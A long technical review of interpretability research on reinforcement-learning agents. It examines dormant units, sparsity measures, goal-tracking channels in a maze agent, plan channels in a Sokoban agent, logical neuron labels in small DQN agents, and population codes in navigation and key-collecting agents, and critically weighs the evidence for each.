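A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose four units have mean activities of 0, 0.1, 2 and 5.9. Dividing each by the layer average of 2 gives scores of 0, 0.05, 1 and 2.95. One unit is dormant if the threshold is 0, and two are dormant if it is 0.1.

Most of their experiments used DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. On Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training, and it rose further when the algorithm made more weight updates per step of play. The researchers suspected that the cause was the network's training targets, which keep changing because they depend on its own estimates. They tested this with image classifiers, where the number of dormant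 units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. Even in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, the number rose with the usual moving targets and fell with fixed ones.

Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agents' scores. The units removed in this test had exactly zero activation, so removing them could not change the output at that moment, but the scores show that the agents did not need them later either. An observer looking for the goal or the plan can therefore leave such units out.

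A threshold above zero is riskier because it can classify a unit as dormant when the unit is active rarely but strongly. For example, a unit might have an activity of 10 on one step in a thousand and zero otherwise, in a layer whose average activity is 1. Its score is 0.01, so it counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, although its lifetime sparsity is 1. If it responds only when the agent is about to fall, it may be one of the easiest units in the layer to interpret.

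Later studies found that the share of dormant units depends heavily on the network's design. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues trained agents on 16 Procgen games, which have computer-generated levels. Their standard image network flattens its last feature maps into one long list, which makes the next layer much larger at higher resolutions. As the images grew from 48 to 112 pixels on a side, this network's share of dormant units rose on easy levels but fell slightly on hard ones. A version that averages each map to a single number had fewer dormant units in both settings and usually played better. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks with all their connections had a rising share of dormant units late in training and lost learning ability, while networks with sparse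 weights largely avoided that loss.

Trumpp and colleagues think the fall on hard levels suggests that difficult tasks make a network use more of its units. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, gives a reason to doubt that the number of working units measures difficulty. Norton's agents learned Atari games using an image encoder with fixed random weights, followed by a trained layer of 64 units. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units still responded at the end of training. With the same game and encoders, 59 to 63 still responded when Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen.

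Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the encoder's outputs for different screens lie close together and far from zero. A unit with random weights then tends to be active for all of them or for none, and a unit that is never active cannot learn. Subtracting the average screen brings the outputs closer to zero, so more units respond to some screens and not to others. Norton had earlier treated the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity, but now withdraws that conclusion. In image classifiers, harder tasks changed the number of live units, but not in a consistent direction. The study covers only small networks and three games, and most of its comparisons rest on single runs, but the difference in Pong is large.

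An agent can also play well with few live units. In Norton's earlier study, agents with between 3 and 8 live units scored 16 to 20 in Pong, out of a maximum of 21, though they took far longer to train than agents with a trained encoder. So few units are easy to inspect but may be hard to label. If the agent with three live units uses the ball's two coordinates, the ball's direction and the paddle's height, at least one of these four quantities cannot have its own unit.

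Low activity is also an unreliable sign that a unit has stopped learning, although many researchers count dormant units to detect this. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that, in a network with layer normalisation and shortcuts between layers, the activity score missed units that had stopped learning. Conversely, *PRIME* (2026) points out that a dormant unit may still receive a strong training signal, which is possible when its activity is low but not zero. In systems with several agents, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) describes another group of units associated with slower learning, and resetting them as if they were dormant does not help.

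### How dormant units inflate sparsity

Dormant units make a layer look sparser without making it easier to read, as in the first section's example of 100 units. Adding 12 dead units to the four heading units raises the share of silent units at a typical heading from 50% to 87.5%, but reading the heading still takes more than one unit. The participation ratio stays at 2.7 because a dead unit adds no variance. Reporting sparsity for the live units only would avoid mistaking dead units for a sparser code.

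Researchers who study learning ability report the fraction of active units, which is one minus the share of silent units when units cannot go below zero. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) describes this fraction as a widely used sign of how well a network can still learn, with a fall as a warning. A researcher interested in codes might therefore welcome a fall as growing sparsity, while one interested in learning ability would treat it as damage.

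Dead units alone do not explain the result for the virtual rodent. Lifetime sparsity is undefined for a dead unit, and R4 needed 22 components to cover 85% of its variance, so at least 22 of its 128 units must have responded to the images. Units that responded faintly to only a few images could still have raised the typical sparsity, since the index does not depend on how strong a unit's responses are overall.

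### Sparsity and learning new goals

Sparse activity could also be useful to the agent, because changing the weights for one situation would disturb fewer others if different situations activated different units. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents with sparser activity learn new tasks faster. They trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. They then froze the network up to a layer they called the representation, and trained new layers after it for each of 173 goal locations. Thirty designs with five runs each gave 150 representations. The designs differed in their extra training tasks, such as reconstructing the image, and in the function that produced the representation.

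Some designs used ordinary units that output zero when their input is negative. Others used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which divides the range of each number into 20 intervals and gives each interval its own unit. A unit is active only when the number falls in its interval or, sometimes, in a neighbouring one. FTA turns 32 numbers into 640 units, most of them inactive.

FTA representations helped with goals both similar and dissimilar to the original. Many representations with ordinary units did very well on similar goals, but worse on dissimilar ones than an agent that learned from scratch. Wang and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of units at zero over 1,000 steps of random movement. Among representations with ordinary units, which included the sparsest of all, they found no clear relation between sparsity and success on new goals. The best FTA representations were among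 the least sparse FTA representations. They attribute FTA's success mainly to two other properties: it leaves less work for the later layers, and it keeps situations distinct even when the expected reward is the same.

Wang and colleagues also compared a trained Rainbow agent with the same network before training in three Atari games. Training made the agent's representation significantly sparser, and sparser than in the maze, and the representation helped the agent learn other versions of each game. How much of this increase in sparsity came from selective units cannot be determined from their measure, because it counts a dead unit as silent on every input. Wang and colleagues note that a sparse code normally requires every unit to be active for some inputs. Dormant units accumulate in DQN, from which Rainbow is derived, so they may account for part of the increase.

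### What sparsity implies about single units

Lifetime sparsity depends only on the sizes of a unit's responses. Shuffling the responses among the inputs leaves the index unchanged, but would destroy any meaning the unit had. Four hypothetical units show how loosely the index is related to meaning, if the possible goals and speeds are all equally common:

| Unit | Lifetime sparsity | Can an observer read the quantity from it alone? |
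|---|---|---|
| One of 100 units in the code that gives each goal a different pair | 0.98 | No: it leaves 99 possible goals |
| Equally active for every image from the maze, silent for the other three tasks | 0.75 | Yes: whether the rodent is in the maze |
| Equally active for a random quarter of the images | 0.75 | No |
| Proportional to speed, varying between 4 and 6 | 0.01 | Yes: the speed |

Dimensionality also doesn't show whether an observer can read a quantity from a single unit. If one unit carries a quantity x and another carries y, an observer can read each from its own unit. A layer whose two units carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 contains the same information and has the same participation ratio, because its activity is only a rotation of the original, but neither unit gives x or y alone.

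Activity statistics can still rule out some interpretations of a unit. A unit that is active on 2% of steps cannot be the only one that signals a fact that is true on half of all steps. Even if the fact were true whenever the unit was active, the unit would be active on at most 4% of the steps where the fact is true, which limits its F1 score to about 0.08. The number of live units also limits how many quantities can each have their own unit.

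An observer can tell whether a sparse unit represents anything only by comparing its activity with labels, such as task, reward or orientation. Lindsay and colleagues made this comparison only for whole layers. Linear readouts from layer R4 of the reinforcement-learning network identified the task well and predicted reward and orientation relatively well. But each readout could combine all 128 units, so it could have succeeded whether each task had its own unit or the code was spread over the entire layer.

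## In which agents do single channels carry the goal or the plan?

The clearest cases are a maze agent, in which each of eleven channels shows where the goal is, and a Sokoban agent, in which individual channels show which way each box will move, sometimes dozens of steps ahead. Researchers have also matched single units to logical conditions in much smaller agents that play Blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. The evidence for these labels varies a good deal, because some tests changed the channels themselves and others changed only the agent's situation.

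### The cheese channels of a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top right corner.

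A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels whose active spot moved with the cheese. An observer can read the cheese's location from any one of them, such as channel 55.

To test the labels, the researchers replaced the 11 channels' activity with their activity from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this swap should affect the agent's actions only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

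The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something other than the location of the cheese. A second test, on 30 mazes, measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares and included a control group of channels:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

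About 70% of the cheese channels' effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than expected, and suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. The measure also includes many squares where the cheese's location probably makes little difference to the next move, which would hide part of the effect at decision squares.

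### Retargeting the agent with one number

The researchers then tried to send the agent to places they chose. They set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in channel 55 at the position of a target square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it did not go to every target.

To score this edit, they removed the cheese and computed how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct path to the target. If p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the n correct steps, the score is their geometric mean:

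score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are scores per step, so the small difference compounds with distance. An agent that takes the right step with probability 0.647 walks ten steps without an error 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. The edits helped at every distance, but targets far from the route to the top right corner remained harder to reach.

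Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. That is plausible, but some of the shortfall may come from the edit itself, because raising a single number only crudely imitates the activity that real cheese produces.

The paper describes the goal representation as redundant and distributed. In the terms used here, it is a localised code with at least 11 imperfect copies rather than a population code, because one channel is enough to read the location. Redundancy makes reading easier, since any copy can be used, but it makes control harder, since the copies an experimenter leaves unchanged still encode the old location.

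Reading the cheese's location from channel 55 is also not enough to tell whether the agent will go there. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so an observer who always predicted that it would go to the cheese would be wrong in more than a quarter of them. A prediction from three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time.

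The study found no single channels for the other goal, the corner. The researchers strengthened the agent's tendency to go there by adding a pattern of activity across the whole layer. They obtained this pattern by comparing the layer's activity in a maze with a path to the extreme top right and in a maze without one. Subtracting the pattern did not weaken the tendency. The code for the corner could therefore be either localised or spread out.

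### Sokoban and the network that plays it

The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, where the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

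Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with three recurrent layers, which keep their activity from one step to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, for a total of 96. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and the last layer feeds back into the first. After two billion training steps, the agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

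The network solves more levels if it can process the first board several times before moving. This led earlier researchers to suspect that it plans, even though its design includes no planner and its training rewarded only good play.

### Reading the plan with probes

Taufeeque and colleagues first looked for the plan with linear probes. One probe predicted the boxes' directions, as in the study by Bush and colleagues, and another predicted the agent's. Two more predicted which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next. They then steered the network along each probe's direction, using the intervention formula given earlier, and counted how often the agent behaved as intended.

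The agent tended not to follow edits meant to make it push a box foolishly, such as by trapping it against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried every other direction at a given step and counted the probe as successful if any of them worked.

| Probe | F1 | Success, average over edits | Success, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
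| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. It also helped to explain why the agent sometimes paces in a circle, even though every step lowers its score. The agent apparently does this to give its plan time to form. When it began such a circle, the probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, so its plan was still poor. During the circle, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 otherwise. When the researchers made the network process the first board for six extra steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

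### From probes to channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by members of the same team, returned to this network and found that many of its channels show the plan without a probe. The researchers looked through all 96 channels and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
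| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, repeated on every square |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could recognise |

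The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. For example, a box in row 2, column 3 might have to reach a target in row 4, column 5 by moving down twice and then right twice. A "down" channel is then active at rows 2 and 3 of column 3, and a "right" channel is active at columns 3 and 4 of row 4. An observer can start at the box and follow the active squares to the target.

The maps need some preparation because many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some channels mark a move with negative activity. The researchers found each shift by trying offsets of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the best match.

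Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A single set of channels would have to represent both directions at once. The network avoids this conflict with separate channels for the near future, up to about ten steps ahead, and the more distant future. If one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it, the long-term "down" channel is active there early on. The short-term "down" channel becomes active only after the first box has left the square.

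### Testing the path channels

For the first test, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network refill them from the latest observation. This removed the channels' long-term memory while keeping their activity closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout would have. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

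There are more path channels than other channels, so the researchers also erased the memory of just 37 path channels, chosen at random. The drop was 41.3%, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 other channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. But this test supports only the broad division into path channels and others, because swapping the labels "left" and "right" would not have changed the result.

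A second test did depend on the directions. At each of 10,000 steps of play, the researchers edited channels according to their labels to try to change the agent's next action. They counted a step as a success if any of the alternative actions worked.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-move channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-move channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
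| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Activity along the box probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activity along the agent probe's direction | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% come from channels just before the output, so they show how the network passes on a decision rather than how it plans. The box-movement channels are a better test of the plan, but their lead over the box probe is small. The margins of error are about 2 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe, so the ranges overlap. The probe scores also come from the earlier study, which used harder levels. The channels have a much clearer lead for the agent's own movement, although they succeeded only about half the time. The researchers explain that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the tests included steps when it was.

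According to the paper, the probes score lower because a probe gives weight to every channel that helps it predict. Some of those channels vary with the plan but don't influence the move, so part of each edit is wasted or harmful.

### Using the labels to read the weights

The labels also let the researchers interpret the connections between channels, which gave them a further way to check the labels. If a channel marks pushes to the right, the weights that link it to itself should extend a path along a row. The researchers found such weights, which extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other weights let a path turn a corner. Where a path meets a wall, the activity becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.

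The researchers tested this account by making negative values positive at places where part of a plan was about to disappear. If negative values erase the plan, the neighbouring part of it should then survive. It survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also help the network choose between competing directions.

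The agent chooses between routes by mutual suppression. In a level with two equally short routes to the target, both appeared in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This account also led to an improvement to the agent. On boards larger than those used in training, the activity in the path channels fades before a long path is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the layers' activity by 1.2 slowed this fading, and the largest version of a zigzag level that the network could solve grew from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Larger factors made the activity chaotic on some boards.

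### Four more training runs

One network might have arrived at this code by chance, so the researchers examined four more they had trained from different random starts. This time a program labeled the channels, giving a channel a direction label if its activity separated squares with and without that future move almost perfectly, with a score above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The program found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each of the new networks. All four had short-term and long-term channels, and three or four of each kind of next-move channel. They also had similar weights for extending paths, and most had the pattern of mutual suppression, so the code is not specific to one training run.

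On the original network, the program's labels did not fully match the researchers' hand labels, with an F1 of 73.7% for finding the box and agent channels. The program found 31 box channels where the researchers had listed 20, perhaps because some channels they had classed as combined also predict one direction very well. The replication compares what the channels predict and how they are connected, but it doesn't include the ablations and edits used to test the original network.

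All five networks share the same design and play the same game. Taufeeque and colleagues also read the boxes' directions from a smaller recurrent network, with an F1 of 72.3%, and from a network without recurrence, with an F1 of 84.5%. These results come from probes, so they do not show whether single channels carry the plan in those two networks.

### Channels compared with sparse autoencoders and probes

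Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square. Every interpretable feature they found already had a channel of its own. For the agent's next move, the autoencoder features had F1 scores that were 5.9% lower on average than those of the best channels, and probes on all the channels did about as well as the single channels. The F1 scores for three of the quantities were:

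| Quantity | Best channel | Autoencoder feature | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| Location of targets | 97.8% | 98.0% | – |

The next move is clearly localised, judging by a comparison of the best single channel with a probe on the whole layer. However, the four next-move channels in this comparison are what the later study calls pooled next-move channels, which sit just before the output. The comparison does not cover the long-term plan. The box probe for that plan combined 192 numbers per square from all three layers, and neither study gives the F1 of the best single channel for comparison. The long-term plan may therefore be less neatly localised than the next move.

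### A plan spread over labelled parts

Each movement channel represents one direction, but the plan is spread across 59 of the 96 channels, so whether it is localised depends on what an observer wants to read. One channel is enough to see whether a box will soon move right from a given square. Reconstructing the whole route requires channels for all four directions, plus the long-term channels if boxes will cross the same square twice. These channels resemble the separate units for "red" and "triangle" in the first section.

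About half of the path channels are combined channels, which fit this description less well. One is positive where a box will move left and negative where it will move right, so its sign shows the direction. Another is positive for both down and left, so an observer can't tell the two directions apart from that channel alone, just as they couldn't from a single unit in a population code.

The researchers give two reasons why the network has several channels for each direction. First, some channels represent near moves and others represent distant ones. Second, having channels for the same direction in several layers lets the network plan faster. A layer can pass information only one square further each time it runs, but with "right" channels in several layers, a path can grow by several squares before the agent's next move. The copies in the Sokoban network therefore have partly different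 functions. Nobody has shown why the maze agent has eleven cheese channels.

### Logical labels for single units in small policies

Agents that receive a short list of numbers instead of an image have no channel maps. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated the labelling of neurons for two such agents. One plays Blackjack, and the other plays Lunar Lander, firing engines to land a craft on a pad. Both are small DQN agents with layers of 64 units, and their networks output estimated action values.

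The method first divides each input, such as height or sideways speed, into four ranges, with the boundaries where the agent's estimate of future reward changes most. Each range is a basic concept. A search then combines these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matches the moments when a unit is active. The measure of fit is the Jaccard similarity:

J = states where the unit is active and the formula is true / states where at least one of these holds

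In Lunar Lander, unit 19 matched "left leg on the ground and right leg on the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. In Blackjack, unit 28 matched a hand of 17 or more with a similarity of 0.92. Unit 28's layer feeds directly into the action values, so its contribution to each value is its activity multiplied by a weight. For a hand of 20, its activity was 2.04. Its weights are 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for taking another card, so it added 0.75 to the value of sticking and 0.33 to the value of taking a card, a net difference of about 0.43 towards sticking. 63 other units also contributed to the decision.

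Unit 5 of the Lunar Lander agent is active mainly when the craft is to the right of the pad. At a horizontal position of 0.27, the unit's value was 4.00 and the agent fired the left engine. When Jiang and colleagues moved the craft to −0.24, the unit's value fell to −4.48 and the agent switched to the main engine.

This result shows that unit 5 and the choice of engine both respond to the craft's position. They take it as confirmation that the unit triggers the correction, but they moved the craft rather than changing the unit directly, so every other unit that depends on position could have changed as well. To test whether unit 5 causes the switch, they would have had to leave the craft at 0.27 and silence only that unit.

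Jiang and colleagues also chose these networks partly because they were easy to label. Wider networks earned similar rewards, but their units matched the formulas steadily less well as width increased. Clear labels in a layer of 64 units are therefore weak evidence about larger agents.

### How far can labels given by inspection be trusted?

A unit can closely match a formula without the verbal description of the unit being right. Unit 41 of the Lunar Lander agent matched its formula almost perfectly, at 0.999, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as a detector of "high-energy" states, in which the craft is high up or moving fast. But their formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the sideways speed is between −0.34 and 0.48, which includes a slow, straight descent. "In the air" might be a better description. A unit that is active most of the time is also easy to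 match, because a formula that is always true would score 0.95 on a unit active in 95% of states.

The Sokoban labels describe only part of what the channels do. The researchers checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from 17 features, including the positions of the objects and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.77 for target channels, 0.66 for box movement, 0.51 for agent movement and 0.48 for combined paths. At a correlation of 0.66, the features explain about 44% of the variation in a channel's activity. The correlation for unlabelled channels was still 0.40, close to the 0.48 for combined paths, so labelled and unlabelled channels differ less sharply than the table of groups suggests.

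The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot capture the gradual growth of a plan or the routes that the network rejects. That is reasonable, but their notes also record mixed meanings for some channels. One long-term "down" channel sometimes responds when the agent moves right, and a channel for boxes that move down also responds to the agent's movement in the other three directions. Each label describes only what its channel mainly does, so an observer who relies on a single channel will sometimes misread it.

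Inspecting channels can also miss things. The researchers say that the 21 unlabelled channels are not very useful to the network, but they erased the memory of those channels only together with that of 16 labelled ones, which lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first. This saves steps, but the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan wins, and they could not find the reason in the channels.

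## In which agents is the information spread over many units?

Researchers have described information as spread over many units in several agents, including a maze agent that can take a shortcut, a pole-balancing agent and a simulated rodent. A related case is an agent that collects keys and uses the same channels for every key. In each of these agents, researchers found information about behaviour in a whole layer that they did not find in single units. However, they usually looked for a different quantity in the single units, or didn't look there at all, so in most cases this is not good evidence for a population code.

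### A maze with a shortcut

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an invisible target in the top right corner of a square maze. The target lies at the end of a corridor, which the agent can always enter by a long route. A gap in the corridor's wall provides a shortcut in some episodes, and a pink wall fills it in the others. All the other walls are white, so the pink wall is also the maze's main landmark. Each agent trained with a fixed probability p that the shortcut was open in any episode. By the end of training, agents with p of 0.3 or more used an open shortcut nearly every time, and agents with p of 0.1 used it about half the time.

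The agent sees along 12 lines of sight, and each gives the distance and colour of the wall it meets. The network's recurrent layer has 64 units and feeds both the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward. Liu and Borisyuk recorded this layer at 36 points in training, over 50 episodes with the shortcut open and 50 with it closed.

For each unit they drew a heatmap of its activity across the maze. The value at a point g is a weighted average of the unit's activity h over all recorded steps t,

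h_g = Σ w_t h_t / Σ w_t, with w_t = exp(−d_t² / 2σ²)

where d_t is the agent's distance from g at step t and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Some maps were easy to interpret, with high activity in a corner, in the corridor or near its entrance. Others were too noisy to label. To score the noise, Liu and Borisyuk took the standard deviation within every 5-by-5 window of a map and averaged the results. The noise fell early in training, while the agents were learning the long route, and then levelled off well before most of them had mastered the shortcut.

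A noisy heatmap is poor evidence that a unit is part of a population code for position. The map averages over everything except position, so a unit that clearly represents the direction the agent faces could still have a noisy map. Liu and Borisyuk themselves say that a noisy unit may encode other features more than position.

To look for patterns across units, they then pooled the heatmaps of every agent at every point in training and sorted them into 12 groups with k-means clustering, which groups similar items and gives the average of each group. The averages were much cleaner than most single maps. Some highlighted the corridor, others its entrance or the goal corner, and one looked like an edge detector. The averages came in pairs of opposite sign, and both members of a pair were about equally common, as one would expect when later layers can use a low value as easily as a high one.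 During training, the clearest group for the goal corner became rarer, while the group for the long route's entrance became more common.

Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a network could combine its noisy units to transmit these features cleanly, but the clustering does not test this. Each agent contributed 2,304 maps (64 units at 36 points in training), and averaging maps from many agents removes noise even if no single network does. A direct test would train a probe on one agent's 64 units to detect, for example, whether the agent is in the corridor, and compare the probe with the best single unit.

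### Telling the routes apart

Liu and Borisyuk used UMAP to reduce the 64 numbers at each step to two coordinates while keeping similar patterns close together. In well-trained agents, patterns from before the agent entered the corridor often fell into separate groups according to which way it later went in.

To measure this separation in the original 64 dimensions, they put the steps before the long entrance in one set and the steps before the shortcut in another. They then paired patterns across the two sets so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. This is a form of the Wasserstein distance, and they scaled it as

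W = total distance of the best pairing / (number of pairs × D)

where D is the largest distance between any two patterns in the layer. The score rose throughout training, and agents that used the shortcut more had higher scores.

Differences in what the agents saw may have contributed to this rise, but they do not seem to explain all of it. A skilled agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, so it sees the pink wall only in episodes where it goes the long way round. An unskilled agent takes both routes with the shortcut open, so its two sets of views differ less. But the score of agents with p = 0.8 kept rising after their shortcut use had settled at about 90%, and the link between score and skill remained when Liu and Borisyuk used only episodes without the pink wall.

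In their most careful control, they made every other agent follow the journeys of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time, and recorded how each network responded. All the networks received identical views, but the separation still grew with training. The differences between agents with different values of p shrank or disappeared, so behaviour had contributed to them.

The control shows that training changed how the networks respond to the same journeys. It is weaker evidence that the activity represents an intended route, because the recorded network was not choosing the moves. A pattern that separates the routes here tracks the journey the agent is on, which a recurrent layer could compute from recent views. An agent on its way to the shortcut faces different walls from one on its way to the long entrance, even while the two routes are still close together. A better test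 of intention would compare moments with nearly the same position, direction and recent views but different later routes. Activation patching would be better still. If activity from before the shortcut were placed in an episode where the agent was heading for the long entrance, and the agent then turned towards the shortcut, that would show that the pattern affects the choice of route.

### Why distances cannot settle which code it is

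Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the population, not individual units, encodes the route. But distances between patterns can be the same for both kinds of code. Suppose a layer has four units, both routes are equally common, and each unit has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average on long route | Average on shortcut | Distance | Best single unit | Probe on all four |
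|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit carries the route | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 84% correct | 84% correct |
| Four units share it | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 69% correct | 84% correct |

The two codes differ only in the column for the best single unit. Liu and Borisyuk tested single units for position and for sensitivity to the pink wall, but not for the route.

One of Liu and Borisyuk's results suggests that the units contribute unequally. They scored each unit's sensitivity to the pink wall by how much its heatmap differed between open and closed episodes, and counted units scoring above 20 as sensitive. These units contributed more than the others to the separation of the routes, even in episodes without the pink wall. A few of the sensitive units might be almost enough to identify the route, or many might each help a little. Liu and Borisyuk leave removing such units to future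 work.

The sensitivity score can also be high for a unit that the pink wall doesn't affect. A trained agent moves differently when the shortcut is open, so it faces different directions at the same positions. A unit that responds to direction would then have two different heatmaps. This would help explain why the average score rises as agents learn to take the shortcut.

### An agent that collects keys in order

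The maze agent in the previous section had particular channels for the cheese, its one visible goal. An agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game with several goals, seems to use the same channels for all of them. It must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. The evidence comes from a summary of a master's thesis and covers only this game and one reduced network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15. Most of the results come from a single point in training.

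In one experiment, the researchers recorded the agent's path through a T-shaped maze. For each step, they made four versions of the picture, each with a different object at the same spot: a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They averaged each channel over the whole map and plotted this average along the path, with a separate curve for each object. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

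A constant gap between two curves doesn't affect their correlation. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7 have a correlation of 1. The high correlations therefore fit a code in which the objects share a pattern and the level indicates which object it is. But a channel that didn't respond to the objects at all would also give high correlations, because the maze and the agent's movements were identical in all four versions. The gaps between the curves are better evidence for such a code than the correlations.

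If the level marks the current target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The researchers placed the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. With its activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer, it took the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

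They explain the switch from blue to green by how the channels change during an ordinary episode. Channels hold strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and these values rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average over the map rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8. Adding a constant therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, and the researchers say they are uncertain about it. In the second convolutional layer, directing the agent to the red key required adding a constant of only 0.30, so the direction of the change does not mean the same thing in every layer.

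In the strongest causal test, the researchers set the channels' activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the researchers shuffled the objects. Zero is within the normal range for these channels, so this edit is less artificial than many of the others. The result shows that the channels mark where the agent should go. It gives less support to the idea that their activation level identifies the object, since the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained.

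The researchers removed channels from the edit one at a time and found a set of 13 of the 32 channels that was enough to make the agent avoid an arm every time. Leaving out one channel from that set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Several channels therefore share control over where the agent goes, and some matter more than others.

Sharing channels between targets is still not the same as a population code. If the average level of one channel reliably gave the current target, an observer could read the target from that channel alone, just as one could read speed from a unit whose activity is proportional to speed. The level probably also depends on how much of the maze remains to be visited, in which case the same value could mean different targets in different mazes. The way to find out would be to compare the best single channel with a probe on the whole layer across many mazes,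 but the thesis summary gives only the probe's results for the current target:

| Layer | Current target | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
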